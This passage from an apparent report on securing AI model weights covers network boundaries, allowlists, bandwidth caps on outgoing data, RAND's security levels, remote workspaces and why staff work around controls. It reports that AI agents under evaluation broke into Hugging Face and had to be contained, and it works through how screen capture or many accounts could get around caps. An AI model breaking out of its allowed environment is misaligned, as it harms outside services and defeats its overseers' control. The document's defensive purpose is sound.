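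To stop local copies, the boundary has to separate the servers that hold the weights from the machines researchers work at, including their laptops. Everything that loads a whole checkpoint has to be inside the boundary: the cluster, central storage, notebook servers and many development machines. RAND draws the boundary this way at SL4, where the outside world includes "the AI organization's offices themselves".

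In the earlier example, a researcher's work on a 16 GB model left eleven stray copies. The official copy and the experiment tracker were both on outside services, so the company would first have to bring them inside the boundary. Six copies would still accumulate on the development machine and a seventh in the tracker. But the download to Google Colab would fail, so the 4-bit versions in Google Drive, on the laptop, in OneDrive and in the backup would never be made. She could make a 4-bit version on a notebook server inside the boundary, but could not download it to her laptop. The remaining stray copies would all be on systems the company could search.

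The boundary also has to cover storage that people can reach directly from the internet. Anyone with the link to Microsoft's exposed storage account could download from it, so a limit on traffic from the researchers' own servers would not have prevented those downloads.

### Approved destinations

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protected its research supercomputers, which then ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The network blocked all outgoing connections except those that staff had put on an allowlist. OpenAI kept the allowlist short by using private links, which connect to a cloud service without crossing the public internet, wherever Azure offered them.

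OpenAI also used private links for the storage that held model weights, which reduced the storage's exposure to the internet. More than one person had to approve access to it, and the permission expired after a set time. The company allowed exceptions where research required them, with other controls to compensate.

This account covers traffic to the internet. It describes no cap on the amount of traffic and leaves unclear whether a researcher connected through the company's virtual private network (VPN) could download a checkpoint to a laptop. An allowlist of internet addresses would not prevent such a download.

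It is hardest to decide whether to allow addresses that researchers need for ordinary work. A server that can download public models from Hugging Face can usually also upload to it, so approving the site for downloads also lets Trainer send a private model to a researcher's personal account. One solution is a mirror, an internal server that holds copies of approved public models and software packages. Researchers' machines then download from the mirror and need no connection to the outside site.

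Cloud storage has a similar problem, because a company's account and an employee's personal account may share an address. Ding uploaded Google's documents to a personal Google Cloud account, and Google could hardly have blocked its own cloud service. Code hosts are also hard to block, because many developers can't work without GitHub. The attackers behind the malicious versions of Nx put stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories. Limiting destinations works best when the approved address leads only to the company's own account, which a private link can ensure.

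Accounts of stricter measures at OpenAI appeared in July 2025, based on a *Financial Times* report that relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes the main change, which was to keep internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to use the internet. Employees could work only on projects they had clearance for, a practice called "information tenting". OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and was not responding to a particular incident.

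Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that OpenAI required fingerprint scans in some office areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connected to the internet. These computers are much better isolated than ones that are offline by default, because nobody can open a connection by adding an address to a list of allowed addresses. It is unclear from these accounts which kind of computer held the weights.

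OpenAI had already described the deny-by-default rule in 2024. It may have extended the rule from the research supercomputers to other internal systems by 2025, but the second-hand accounts don't make this clear. Tenting reduces the number of people who can open a checkpoint, but doesn't limit where those people can send it.

OpenAI tightened its network restrictions again after AI agents that it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the frontier-model runs on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then put more barriers between the internet and its riskier or less trusted workloads, which delayed research.

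OpenAI designed the new barriers so that compromising one workload, or one service that supports it, isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This matters for allowlists because the program that enforces the allowlist or forwards approved traffic may have a flaw. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It made these changes mainly to contain AI models, but a barrier that keeps an agent from reaching the internet also makes it harder for a person to send weights there. In August 2026 OpenAI was still moving workloads to the new setup.

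### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

A cap on quantity takes advantage of the size of large models. Without a cap, a 1 TB model would cross a 1 Gbit/s connection in 2 hours 13 minutes, which leaves a security team little time to react. If the cap applies to everything a thief can send, then

data lost before detection = rate of transfer × time to detection

xAI says it took 17 days to discover the copying it alleges against Li. In 17 days a 1 Gbit/s connection could carry 184 TB. At 400 KB an hour, one of the rates that RAND suggests, it would carry 163 MB. Even if a company took 19 months to notice, as Google did with Ding's main series of uploads, a thief limited to that rate would have only about 5.5 GB.

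In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. The system can block a transfer if it detects an unusual amount of outgoing traffic that might be a theft. Most of the other controls Anthropic described were standard among security-conscious companies, but it called this one more unusual and experimental.

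Blocking unusual traffic may protect a model less than a low cap would, because a thief who knows what normal traffic looks like can try to stay within it. The protection depends on how much data normally leaves. Anthropic expected to lower its limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty removing a model before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It gave no figures for the limits in 2025, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would have taken.

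To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to improve the limits and its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

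### RAND's rate-limited interface

At SL3, RAND no longer lets even authorised staff read the weights directly. They have to use an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND describes three kinds, one of which is rate-limited. (The others are a set of reviewed functions and an isolated network.)

The rate-limited interface lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights. They send code and data in through one connection, and results come out through another, which has a strict rate limit. A researcher can therefore load the model, record its activations, change its weights and run the changed version without taking the model off the server.

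RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights. Its example limit for the outgoing connection is 400 KB an hour, which is about 890 bits per second, though RAND states "about 100". It also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month to use as they wish, with a firm limit on the number of accounts, such as 50.

The quota suits research better than the hourly rate because the amount of data researchers need to take out varies. Someone may take nothing out for three weeks and then need 300 MB of results for a paper. At 400 KB an hour, transferring the results would take a month. With a quota it could take seconds, but a thief could also take a gigabyte in seconds.

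RAND advises companies to set these limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its size in memory, and preferably smaller. A 1 TB checkpoint stored at 16 bits per weight shrinks to 250 GB at 4 bits. If a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model is enough to be dangerous, the amount to protect is about 63 GB, a sixteenth of the original. Researchers reported in January 2026 that weights can be compressed further than people had assumed, which calls for lower limits.

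With the tenfold reduction, a thief would need to transfer 100 GB to steal a 1 TB model. The table compares RAND's examples with a cap on total outgoing traffic.

| Limit | Most that can leave in a year | Share of the full 1 TB | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connection at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 28.5 years |
| One account at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 100 months |
| Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |
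| All accounts together, 1% of 1 TB a year | 10 GB | 1% | 10 years |
| All accounts together, 1% of 100 GB a year | 1 GB | 0.1% | 100 years |

One dishonest researcher would need 100 months, or more than eight years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. With fifty accounts, it would take only two months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who broke into the system that manages the accounts might be able to use all fifty.

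RAND's monthly quotas don't fit within its own annual limit for a 1 TB model. The limit is 1% of the model's size, or 10 GB a year, but fifty accounts using their full quotas would send 600 GB. Even one account could exceed the limit by sending its full 12 GB. Fifty full quotas would stay within 1% only if the model were at least 60 TB, or 600 TB with the tenfold reduction. The company therefore has to cap total outgoing traffic as well as each account's.

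A total cap of 10 GB a year, shared equally among fifty researchers, would give each about 17 MB a month. A stricter cap of 1 GB a year would give each about 1.7 MB a month. Researchers would not all need the same amount, so the company could keep a common allowance and let each person draw up to 1 GB from it. This individual quota would prevent one stolen account from using up the whole allowance at once.

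The length of the quota period matters too. If monthly quotas reset on the first of the month, fifty accounts could use one month's quota on the last day and the next month's a day later, removing 100 GB in two days. A daily limit on the total across all accounts would prevent this and give the security team time to investigate.

These limits apply to research results. Companies sometimes have to move a whole model, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each such copy, and wants the company to record it. Without a separate procedure for these copies, staff would have a reason to keep an unrestricted connection for occasional use.

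### Limits in hardware

Software enforces the SL3 limits, so someone who takes control of the software may be able to lift them. RAND notes that an attacker with an employee's login might reset the counters that limit a customer's use of a model. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables that can carry only a little data.

The SL4 limit also covers more traffic than the SL3 limit. At SL3, a company can give customers and researchers different interfaces to the model, and the 1% cap applies only to the rate-limited one. At SL4, the cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected set-up, including the one that carries answers to customers. RAND suggests an SL4 cap of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says a more accurate figure will require more research.

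For a 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year, or about 12,700 bits per second, which is slower than a mid-1990s dial-up modem. At about four bytes per token of English text, that rate allows roughly 400 tokens a second. This would be enough for a small research group, but a public chat service would need far more.

RAND allows a company to have several protected set-ups, each with its own copy of the weights. If the cap on outgoing traffic applies to each set-up separately, the company can serve more customers by adding set-ups. But it then has more copies to guard, and a thief with access to several could take a different part of the model from each.

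At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network, counting every form of communication. For a 1 TB model, that is twelve times the SL4 limit. The protection at SL5 comes more from review than from the size limit, because several people have to approve anything that leaves, and RAND expects this to happen rarely.

### What fits under a cap

Most research produces results that are tiny compared with the model. Wang and colleagues, who looked for traces of fine-tuning, recorded two models' activations for the first five tokens of 10,000 passages. Suppose each model has 4,096 activations in the layer they measured, stored at 2 bytes each. The raw recordings would take up 2 × 10,000 × 5 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 819 MB. If the server compares the models and sends back only the average difference at each of the five positions, it sends about 41 KB.

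| What leaves | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour | Share of a 1 GB monthly quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average differences in activations | 41 KB | 6 minutes | 0.004% |
| A graph | 200 KB | 30 minutes | 0.02% |
| A thousand answers of 500 words | 3 MB | 7.5 hours | 0.3% |
| A LoRA adapter | 35 MB | 3.6 days | 3.5% |
| Raw activations | 819 MB | 85 days | 82% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 4 GB | 14 months | 4 months' quota |
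| The effective 100 GB of a 1 TB model | 100 GB | 28.5 years | 100 months' quota |

Researchers could do a lot within the quota if they ran heavy calculations on the server and downloaded only the results. They would have to plan for this, and software that routinely downloads raw data would need changes. A graph viewer that sends a new image every time the user moves the mouse, for example, could use up a month's quota in an afternoon. RAND expects that companies may have to develop tools that use less data and keep people from exhausting their quota by accident.

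The adapter fits under the quota as easily as the research results do. This may not matter much if its base model is secret and too large to copy out quickly. But a safety researcher who trains a backdoor into an open model may produce a hazardous adapter, and the quota does nothing to contain it.

Small models are also hard to protect this way. Four researchers with full quotas could together remove the 8-billion-parameter model in a day. Lowering the yearly cap to 1% of that model's 4 GB would leave fifty people 40 MB to share, or 0.8 MB each, which is too little for one batch of a thousand answers. RAND concedes that rate limits may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

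Thieves have also taken documents, source code and credentials from technology companies, and these can easily fit within 1 GB. A model's architecture can too, and RAND points out that an engineer can memorize it. A company still needs access controls and DLP to protect all of these, even if its cap makes stealing a large model very slow.

### Whether the limits are worth their cost

RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed about the benefits and costs of limiting output. Some thought limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and have little effect on legitimate work. Others thought limits would not work and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND does not say how many experts held each view or what kind of work they had in mind.

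The type of work probably explains part of the disagreement about cost. Someone running a benchmark needs only the scores and perhaps the answers, while someone debugging a model may need to look at many intermediate values. Much of the debugging can still happen on the server if the tools run there and send back only what the person asks to see. But RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software has full access to the weights, so without changes it fits none of RAND's three interfaces.

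The sceptics are also right that a cap can fail. The company may overlook a connection or a copy outside the boundary, set the cap according to the model's full size, or grant so many exceptions that the cap hardly matters. It may also host copies with outside partners. In 2025, Anthropic said the controls it required of such partners included access approval, audit logs and penetration testing. It did not mention bandwidth limits, though the list may not have been complete.

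Limiting output is still useful. In the example above, a cap on total output lengthens the theft from two hours to ten years, as long as it covers every way out. The dispute about how much a cap would hinder researchers is harder to settle from outside, because AI companies have not published figures on how much data their researchers take from weight servers. A company could measure this for a few months before imposing a cap. If most researchers took out less than 20 MB a month, a total limit of 10 GB a year for fifty people would be realistic. If they routinely took out several gigabytes, the company would have to change the researchers' tools first or accept a looser limit.

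Even a loose limit would prevent most copies made for convenience. If the company allowed each researcher 10 GB a month, ten times RAND's example, copying a 140 GB checkpoint to a laptop would take 14 months, and the researcher would almost certainly run the experiment on the server instead. The same limit might not stop a patient spy with access to many accounts.

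## Virtual desktops, remote workspaces and locked-down laptops

A researcher who can't copy a checkpoint to her laptop can still work on it by connecting to the server where it is stored. Companies can set this up in several ways, which differ mainly in what data can pass back to the laptop.

### Four arrangements

A virtual desktop is a complete desktop, with its own files and programs, that runs on a server. The user's device receives video of it and sends back key presses and mouse movements. The software can often share a clipboard between the two machines, or make the device's disk appear as a folder on the virtual desktop. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, in which administrators can allow or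 block this sharing for each project.

A researcher using a remote development server works on its files from an editor on her laptop. The editor usually connects through secure shell (SSH), a standard way to run commands on another computer. The code runs on the server, but the editor has to fetch the text of each file she opens. SSH can also copy whole files and carry traffic for other programs (tunnelling).

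A browser notebook on a company server works like Google Colab, except that the company controls the machine. The web page shows the code and its results, and notebook software usually lets users download files. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes a research environment that offers a file browser and Jupyter, a popular notebook program. The data owner there reviews results by hand before release, because the developers have not yet built a monitored export process.

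A locked-down laptop does little except log the user in and open a connection. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from the AI-safety group Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, suggest one with a minimal operating system and no working USB, printer or external-display connections. A company's staff could use such a laptop to reach a virtual desktop or a notebook.

| Arrangement | Where code runs | Where files are | What can still reach the user's device |
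|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual desktop | Server | Server | The screen; also the clipboard and files, if sharing is on |
| Remote development server | Server, apart from the editor | Server, plus the text of open files on the laptop | Any file, unless the company blocks copying and tunnels |
| Browser notebook on a company server | Server, apart from the web page's display | Server | Results on the page, the clipboard, and downloads unless the company disables them |
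| Locked-down laptop | Server | Server | The screen |

### Inspecting activations in two ways

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of its original, as Wang and colleagues did. Each model has 8 billion parameters and takes up 16 GB.

On a virtual desktop, she opens a notebook and loads both models from central storage. The loading library caches them on the server. Her code records the activations, saves 819 MB of them to the server's disk and draws a graph. Her laptop receives only a picture of the graph.

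A researcher using a virtual desktop could still end up with a local copy of the model if disk sharing is on. Her laptop's disk then looks like any other folder, and a checkpoint she saves there goes to the laptop. If the virtual desktop also has a web browser that can reach the internet, she can upload the model to her own Google Drive and download it at home. The server behind the virtual desktop therefore needs to restrict outbound internet traffic.

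With a remote editor, she runs the same code on the same server, and the models and activations stay there. To see the graph, she can open the server's notebook in her laptop's browser through a tunnel. She might instead copy the 819 MB of activations to the laptop because her plotting tools are there. The weights would remain only on the server, but the same command can copy a checkpoint just as easily.

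She could also make a copy by running the code in an editor window connected to the laptop instead of the server. The library would then download the model to the laptop's cache if the laptop had a saved login for the model's repository and the network allowed the download. She might notice only that the model was slow to load.

Arenas and colleagues thought SSH's copying tools were so convenient that researchers would probably use them even if a policy forbade it. They believed SSH could be about as safe as a virtual desktop if those tools were blocked and researchers connected from managed devices on managed networks. But they found the blocking unreliable and did not recommend SSH for sensitive projects without more research. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing security configuration* forbids SSH and allows connections only through the remote desktop.

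### How much a screen can carry

Volkov and colleagues describe a screen and keyboard as giving "human-bandwidth" access to data, which is true when someone reads or photographs the numbers. A screen with 5,000 hexadecimal digits shows 2.5 KB, so a 4 GB model would fill 1.6 million screens. Photographing one screen every ten seconds would take about six months.

Software that records the screen can copy data much faster. A 1920 × 1080 display has about 2.1 million pixels. If each pixel carried one bit and the picture changed ten times a second, the screen could in theory carry 2.6 MB a second, or 4 GB in 26 minutes. Video compression would reduce that rate, perhaps by a lot. Arenas and colleagues concluded that neither a virtual desktop nor SSH can fully prevent copying by automated screen capture.

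A company can keep recording software off a managed laptop, but it can't stop someone from recording the screen with a phone. OpenSAFELY, a service for research on English patient records, relies on rules for this. Its *Policies for Researchers* forbid users to share unreleased results by recording or sharing the screen, copying them out by hand, or letting someone look over their shoulder.

The screen images a virtual desktop sends also conflict with limits on outgoing data. If the desktop uses 5 Mbit/s, it sends 2.25 GB an hour, and a researcher would use up RAND's suggested monthly quota of 1 GB in less than half an hour. A company that wants both virtual desktops and the quota would have to exempt the screen images, leaving its largest outgoing channel uncapped. A text-only SSH session needs far less data, since it could send 80 screens of 5,000 characters in an hour using only 400 KB.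 Files are easier to copy over SSH than through a virtual desktop, but SSH would be easier to use under a strict cap.

### Functions that do not return the weights

RAND's rate-limited interface lets researchers run any code but limits how much data comes out. Another of RAND's SL3 options restricts researchers to functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse for extracting the full weights.

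The simplest such function takes text and returns the model's next tokens or its scores for them. Fine-tuning needs more than this, so RAND suggests two more functions for trusted researchers.

The first runs a forward pass, the model's ordinary calculation from input to output. The researcher sends embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, and receives the results from the final layer. She then calculates a loss, which measures how far the results are from what she wanted.

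The other function runs the calculation backwards. If the model turns an input *x* into an output *y*, and the researcher's loss is *L*, she sends the gradient of *L* with respect to *y*. The server returns

∂*L*/∂*x* = (∂*y*/∂*x*)ᵀ ∂*L*/∂*y*

The derivative ∂*y*/∂*x* shows how small changes in the input would change the loss. The server needs the weights to calculate it, but doesn't send them. RAND does not explain how fine-tuning would then update the weights. Presumably the server would make the changes and keep the new version.

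These functions return more data for longer text. For 100 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, each call returns about 0.8 MB. After about 20,000 calls, the server would have sent as many bytes as a 16 GB model contains. The protection comes from how little those numbers reveal about the weights, so the security team has to assess what someone could work out from many calls.

A function that returns one weight at a time fails this test. A reviewer who considered only one call might approve it, but a program making a million calls a second could collect all 8 billion weights in about 2 hours 13 minutes.

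RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any loss function they choose and see the resulting loss. Training losses often include a penalty for large weights, so a loss function may have a legitimate reason to read the weights, but a user could write one that reveals them.

Activations pose a similar problem. The final-layer function does not provide the middle-layer activations that Wang and colleagues measured. A function that returned any layer's output for any input vector could expose the layer's weights, because enough input-output pairs determine a matrix. A safer version would accept only ordinary text and return averages over thousands of passages. That would be enough for this measurement, but a different one would need another function and another review. At SL4, RAND wants at least 24 hours between proposing a change to this code and approving it, so that several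 people have time to spot a malicious change.

### Isolated rooms and networks

RAND's remaining option lets engineers run any code on the weights and see unlimited results, but only inside an isolated room or network. The computers have no outside network connection, and their USB ports, Bluetooth and other external connections are disabled. Security staff make sure nobody brings storage devices in or out.

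RAND considers an isolated network with direct access to weights promising for the most flexible work, though more expensive and harder to scale. It assumes that people can't carry much information out in their heads or on paper, but expects that making sure nobody is carrying a digital device may become harder. At SL3, RAND would allow 50 people to use such a network, compared with 100 for the rate-limited interface.

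Researchers might not have to replace popular debugging and interpretability software, although RAND says that the software as it stands fits none of its three options. The software could run unchanged in an isolated network, which allows any code, or behind the rate-limited interface if it sent back little enough data. Only the option of reviewed functions would definitely require a different program.

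At SL5, RAND expects companies to put part or all of their research environment, including at least some interpretability work, inside a completely isolated network. Nobody would be allowed to work on the system alone.

### Secure environments for health and social data

Researchers who study medical, census and other personal records have worked in secure environments for years. One example is SAIL, a databank run from Swansea, Wales. *Concealment and discovery* describes how SAIL's developers removed copy and paste from its virtual environment and disabled file copying. Researchers can take out only aggregate results, such as statistical tables, and only after a review.

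The Alan Turing Institute's design has five tiers. Arenas and colleagues assign a tier to each piece of work as a whole, including its data, planned analysis and expected results, because combining two harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive. The controls below come mainly from the institute's *Determine security tier*, which covers Tiers 1 to 3.

| Tier | Typical data | User's device | Copy and paste | Internet access from inside | Software packages |
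|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Public, or suitable for publication | Any | Allowed | Allowed | Any |
| 2 | Confidential but low-risk | Any | Blocked | Blocked | Two public collections |
| 3 | Personal or commercially sensitive | Managed | Blocked | Blocked | Approved packages only |
| 4 | Likely to attract states or organised crime, or dangerous to people if disclosed | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

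The tiers reflect different threats. At Tier 2, Arenas and colleagues worried most about well-meaning researchers taking shortcuts and data being less anonymous than people believed. At Tier 3, they also worried about outside attackers. The 2019 design relied on a policy against copying and pasting out of Tier 2, but according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers*, the software now blocks it. Tier 3 users must also work in rooms with controlled entry.

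The Alan Turing Institute's *Built-in technical controls* specifies that researchers can read the source data only from inside the environment and can't change it. In the 2019 design, they save results in a separate output area. An independent referee checks the results together with the script that produced them.

OpenSAFELY keeps researchers further from the data. They write their analysis code using dummy records with the same structure as the real ones. Once the code works, the service runs it on the real records in the data centres of the companies that already hold them. Researchers see only tables, graphs and logs, in a secure viewer called Airlock that restricts very large files and certain file types.

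To take results out, the researcher has to explain why they are needed and what she has done to protect patients' privacy, according to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025). Two trained checkers then review each file separately. They can approve it, reject it or ask for changes.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that researchers made 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and that checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. Some of these answers asked for changes, so the final release could take longer. Reviewers timed their work on 75 requests and spent less than ten minutes on about 55% of them and less than thirty on about 95%. Most of the wait was therefore probably time in a queue, which more checkers could shorten.

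Other researchers have had a harder time. Iveson and Deary (2019), in *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*, describe using a secure room in Edinburgh over 442 days in 2017 and 2018. They had to submit ten forms to get the statistical software they needed: seven for packages, two for their dependencies, and one for a newer version of the main program. When their dataset turned out to lack a variable, staff extracted a new one within two days, but a staff shortage delayed access to it for another 40 days.

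The facility also lengthened its timetable for checking intermediate results from 5 working days to 10, and for final results from 15 to 20. This is one team's experience, but an AI company could cause the same delays by understaffing its secure environment or leaving out common software.

The people who run secure data environments report few security failures. For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues interviewed 22 people. None reported a breach serious enough to require notifying the authorities, though two acknowledged procedural lapses, such as a researcher asking to export data against the rules. Operators can't report thefts they haven't noticed, so this is only moderate evidence that the controls work.

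### How weights differ from patient records

A limit on the amount of outgoing data protects a large model much better than it protects a patient database, because a single leaked weight is harmless but a single patient's record can do harm. Checkers therefore look for small disclosures of patient data even in small files.

The checking itself is harder to transfer. Checkers can read tables and graphs, but *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* says they have little experience with outputs that people can't check by reading. Trained models are a particular problem because, as *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* warns, an exported model's weights may reveal personal data from its training, either by accident or because a researcher hid the data there.

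Of the 22 participants in Kavianpour and colleagues' study, 5 allowed researchers to export AI models, 8 prohibited it, and 5 would consider it in future. OpenSAFELY bars users from running neural networks and large language models without special permission, partly because there is no recognised way to check whether releasing some types of model would expose patients' data.

AI researchers produce files of this kind every day. A checker who opened 819 MB of activations would see only numbers and couldn't tell whether some of them were weights. The Turing's practice of reviewing the script would help, because the checker could rerun it and compare its output with the researcher's file. The researcher could also ask to release only a graph or the 41 KB of averages.

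AI research also differs in speed. The median OpenSAFELY project had made two release requests when the Bennett Institute counted. An AI researcher may run dozens of small tests in a day, each depending on the last, so she would need to see the results immediately inside the secure environment and request a release only for the few she wanted to take out.

OpenSAFELY's use of dummy data could also work for some AI research. A researcher could develop her code on a small public model with a similar design, then submit the code to run on the secret model. This would suit a planned measurement such as the one by Wang and colleagues. It would be less useful for debugging, because the fault might appear only in the secret model.

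Health data also provides little evidence about whether a remote desktop would keep out the most capable attackers, such as intelligence agencies. Tier 4 is meant for data that states may try to steal, and they might also try to steal the weights of a frontier model. The Turing has not yet worked on a Tier 4 project and has done only limited thinking about what controls one would need. The experience with patient records does suggest that researchers can do useful work without local copies.

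### Secure rooms for outside auditors

Giving a model's weights to outside auditors puts a copy beyond the company's control. Volkov and colleagues consider black-box access inadequate for a good audit, and after the LLaMA and Mistral leaks they worried that companies would give auditors nothing more. They proposed letting auditors work with the weights in secure rooms like those governments use for classified information.

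Auditors would hand in their phones and other belongings before entering. Armed guards would protect the room, which would block sound and electromagnetic signals, and staff would regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, an auditor could examine the model freely but could not take out paper or storage devices.

As a less strict alternative to the room, Volkov and colleagues suggest giving auditors locked-down laptops that connect to the company's research system. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock a laptop remotely. Unlike the room, this would not stop an auditor from photographing the screen with a phone.

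Volkov and colleagues think secure rooms could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, perhaps using existing rooms. Academic researchers could then study models they otherwise couldn't access. But this is an opinion piece, and they leave the cost analysis for later. They also ask whether the inconvenience would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten, and don't offer an estimate.

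The two leaks are also weak evidence for the proposal because, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge, neither involved an audit. A customer building a product, like the one that leaked Mistral's model, could hardly do all its work in a guarded room. The mixed AuditBench results also suggest that auditors may gain less from the weights than the proposal assumes.

Secure rooms would need access to enough computing power to run a frontier model. If the GPUs were in the room, the company would have to send a copy of the weights there and guard it. If the room were connected to the company's own servers, the weights could stay where they were, but the room would no longer be isolated and the company would have to secure the connection. The connected room is probably better for a short audit because it avoids creating another copy of the weights.

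## Why researchers work around the controls

Researchers can do most of their work on a company's servers, but some will still copy a checkpoint to a laptop because the remote desktop is slow or an approval hasn't arrived. Breaking a security rule to get legitimate work done is called a workaround. Arenas and colleagues planned for workarounds, as well as accidents and deliberate attacks, when they designed the Alan Turing Institute's secure environments. Their example of a workaround is a well-meaning researcher copying a dataset to a personal device.

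### Workarounds, accidents, exceptions and theft

| | Did the person mean to move the file? | Did it break a rule? | What was it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround | Yes | Yes | Legitimate work |
| Accident | No | Usually | Nothing |
| Approved exception | Yes | No, because someone with authority agreed first | Legitimate work |
| Theft | Yes | Yes | The person's own gain, or someone else's |

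Moving a file on purpose counts as a workaround even if the researcher doesn't know that a rule forbids it, though telling her about the rule may be enough to stop her.

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, has had data exposed both by accident and through something close to theft. According to Arab 48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026), a press investigation found that approved researchers had posted data on GitHub by mistake while sharing their analysis code. UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal notices in the second half of 2025 to get such files removed. In April 2026, someone offered the volunteers' data for sale on Alibaba, a Chinese shopping site. Neither was a workaround, because the researchers never meant to publish the data and the attempted sale had no research purpose.

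Three cases involving weights are harder to classify.

Two days before a paper is due, a researcher might copy a 4-bit model to her laptop because the cluster's queue is full. If the company bans local copies, this is a workaround unless her manager has the authority to make an exception and does so beforehand. After she submits the paper, she needs the copy only if the reviewers ask for another experiment, but it stays on the laptop until someone deletes it.

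Another researcher saves a checkpoint to his personal cloud account because the approved one is full. This is also a workaround, even though the weights have left the company's control. Anyone who breaks into his account gets the model, even though he meant no harm. If he had been signed in to the wrong account by mistake, it would be an accident with the same result.

A departing employee might keep a model that he trained and sincerely regards as his own. Ding gave Google's investigator a similar reason, that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. The model normally belongs to the employer, so knowingly keeping it is much closer to theft, though a court would look at the employee's contract and intent. It isn't a workaround, because he no longer has any work to do for the company. The case is less clear if he copied the model a year earlier to meet a deadline and forgot about it.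 That copy began as a workaround, and he does something worse only if he keeps it after remembering it or being asked about it by the company.

A log of file transfers may look the same in all three cases, so the company usually has to ask the person what the copy was for.

Sometimes researchers break no rule because no rule covers what they are doing. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which reports interviews about unapproved AI use in critical infrastructure, quotes a participant whose colleagues used approved technology on data they were allowed to see, but in ways nobody had assessed. The same is true of a researcher who saves a checkpoint to the company's OneDrive under a policy that mentions only documents. The company needs to address checkpoints in the policy before it can fault the researcher.

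### Why employees break security rules

Research on this question began with passwords. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of a technology company and the rest from users at organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be higher.

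Many of these people broke the rules because the rules didn't suit their work. Some wrote passwords down because they had to keep changing them. At the technology company, people who worked in groups thought a shared password made more sense, but the company insisted on individual ones. Adams and Sasse found that having to get round one rule made people respect the company's security less as a whole, and so made them more careless with other passwords. Security staff then made the rules stricter because they had concluded that users were careless by nature.

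Most users behaved securely when they could see a reason to. At the construction company, where the threats were obvious, they were exemplary with their own passwords. But when nobody told users which information was sensitive, they often misjudged it. They recognised that personnel files needed protection but often thought customer databases and financial data mattered less.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their reasons depended on how complying would burden or benefit them, and on how they thought it would burden or benefit the company. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited budget of effort for security and stops complying when it runs out. SoS-VO's *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide presentation on their work, adds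 that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates across all of a person's security tasks.

As a simplified example, suppose a researcher will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day. She spends 5 minutes logging in, 10 waiting for approvals and 10 on delays in the remote desktop, which adds up to 25. The company then starts reviewing every graph she exports, which takes another 10 minutes and brings her total to 35. To get back under her limit, she copies the model to her laptop, breaking an older and more important rule. She now avoids both the desktop delays and the review, so her total falls to 15 minutes.

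*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the US and UK, from departments such as customer service, finance, network maintenance and IT. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it.

Many of them still broke the rules:

- 47 said that following the rules slowed their work.
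- 53 said that a security control had blocked their work, and 43 had responded with practices the company did not prescribe.
- 38 had devised their own solutions because IT support or the process for getting access was slow. Of all the participants, 13 described colleagues using each other's accounts.
- 12 kept local copies of files they were working on because of problems with the company's remote connection.

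The researchers called these homemade arrangements "shadow security" because the employees were trying to protect the company in their own way. One employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards as a precaution, but deleted files are often recoverable.

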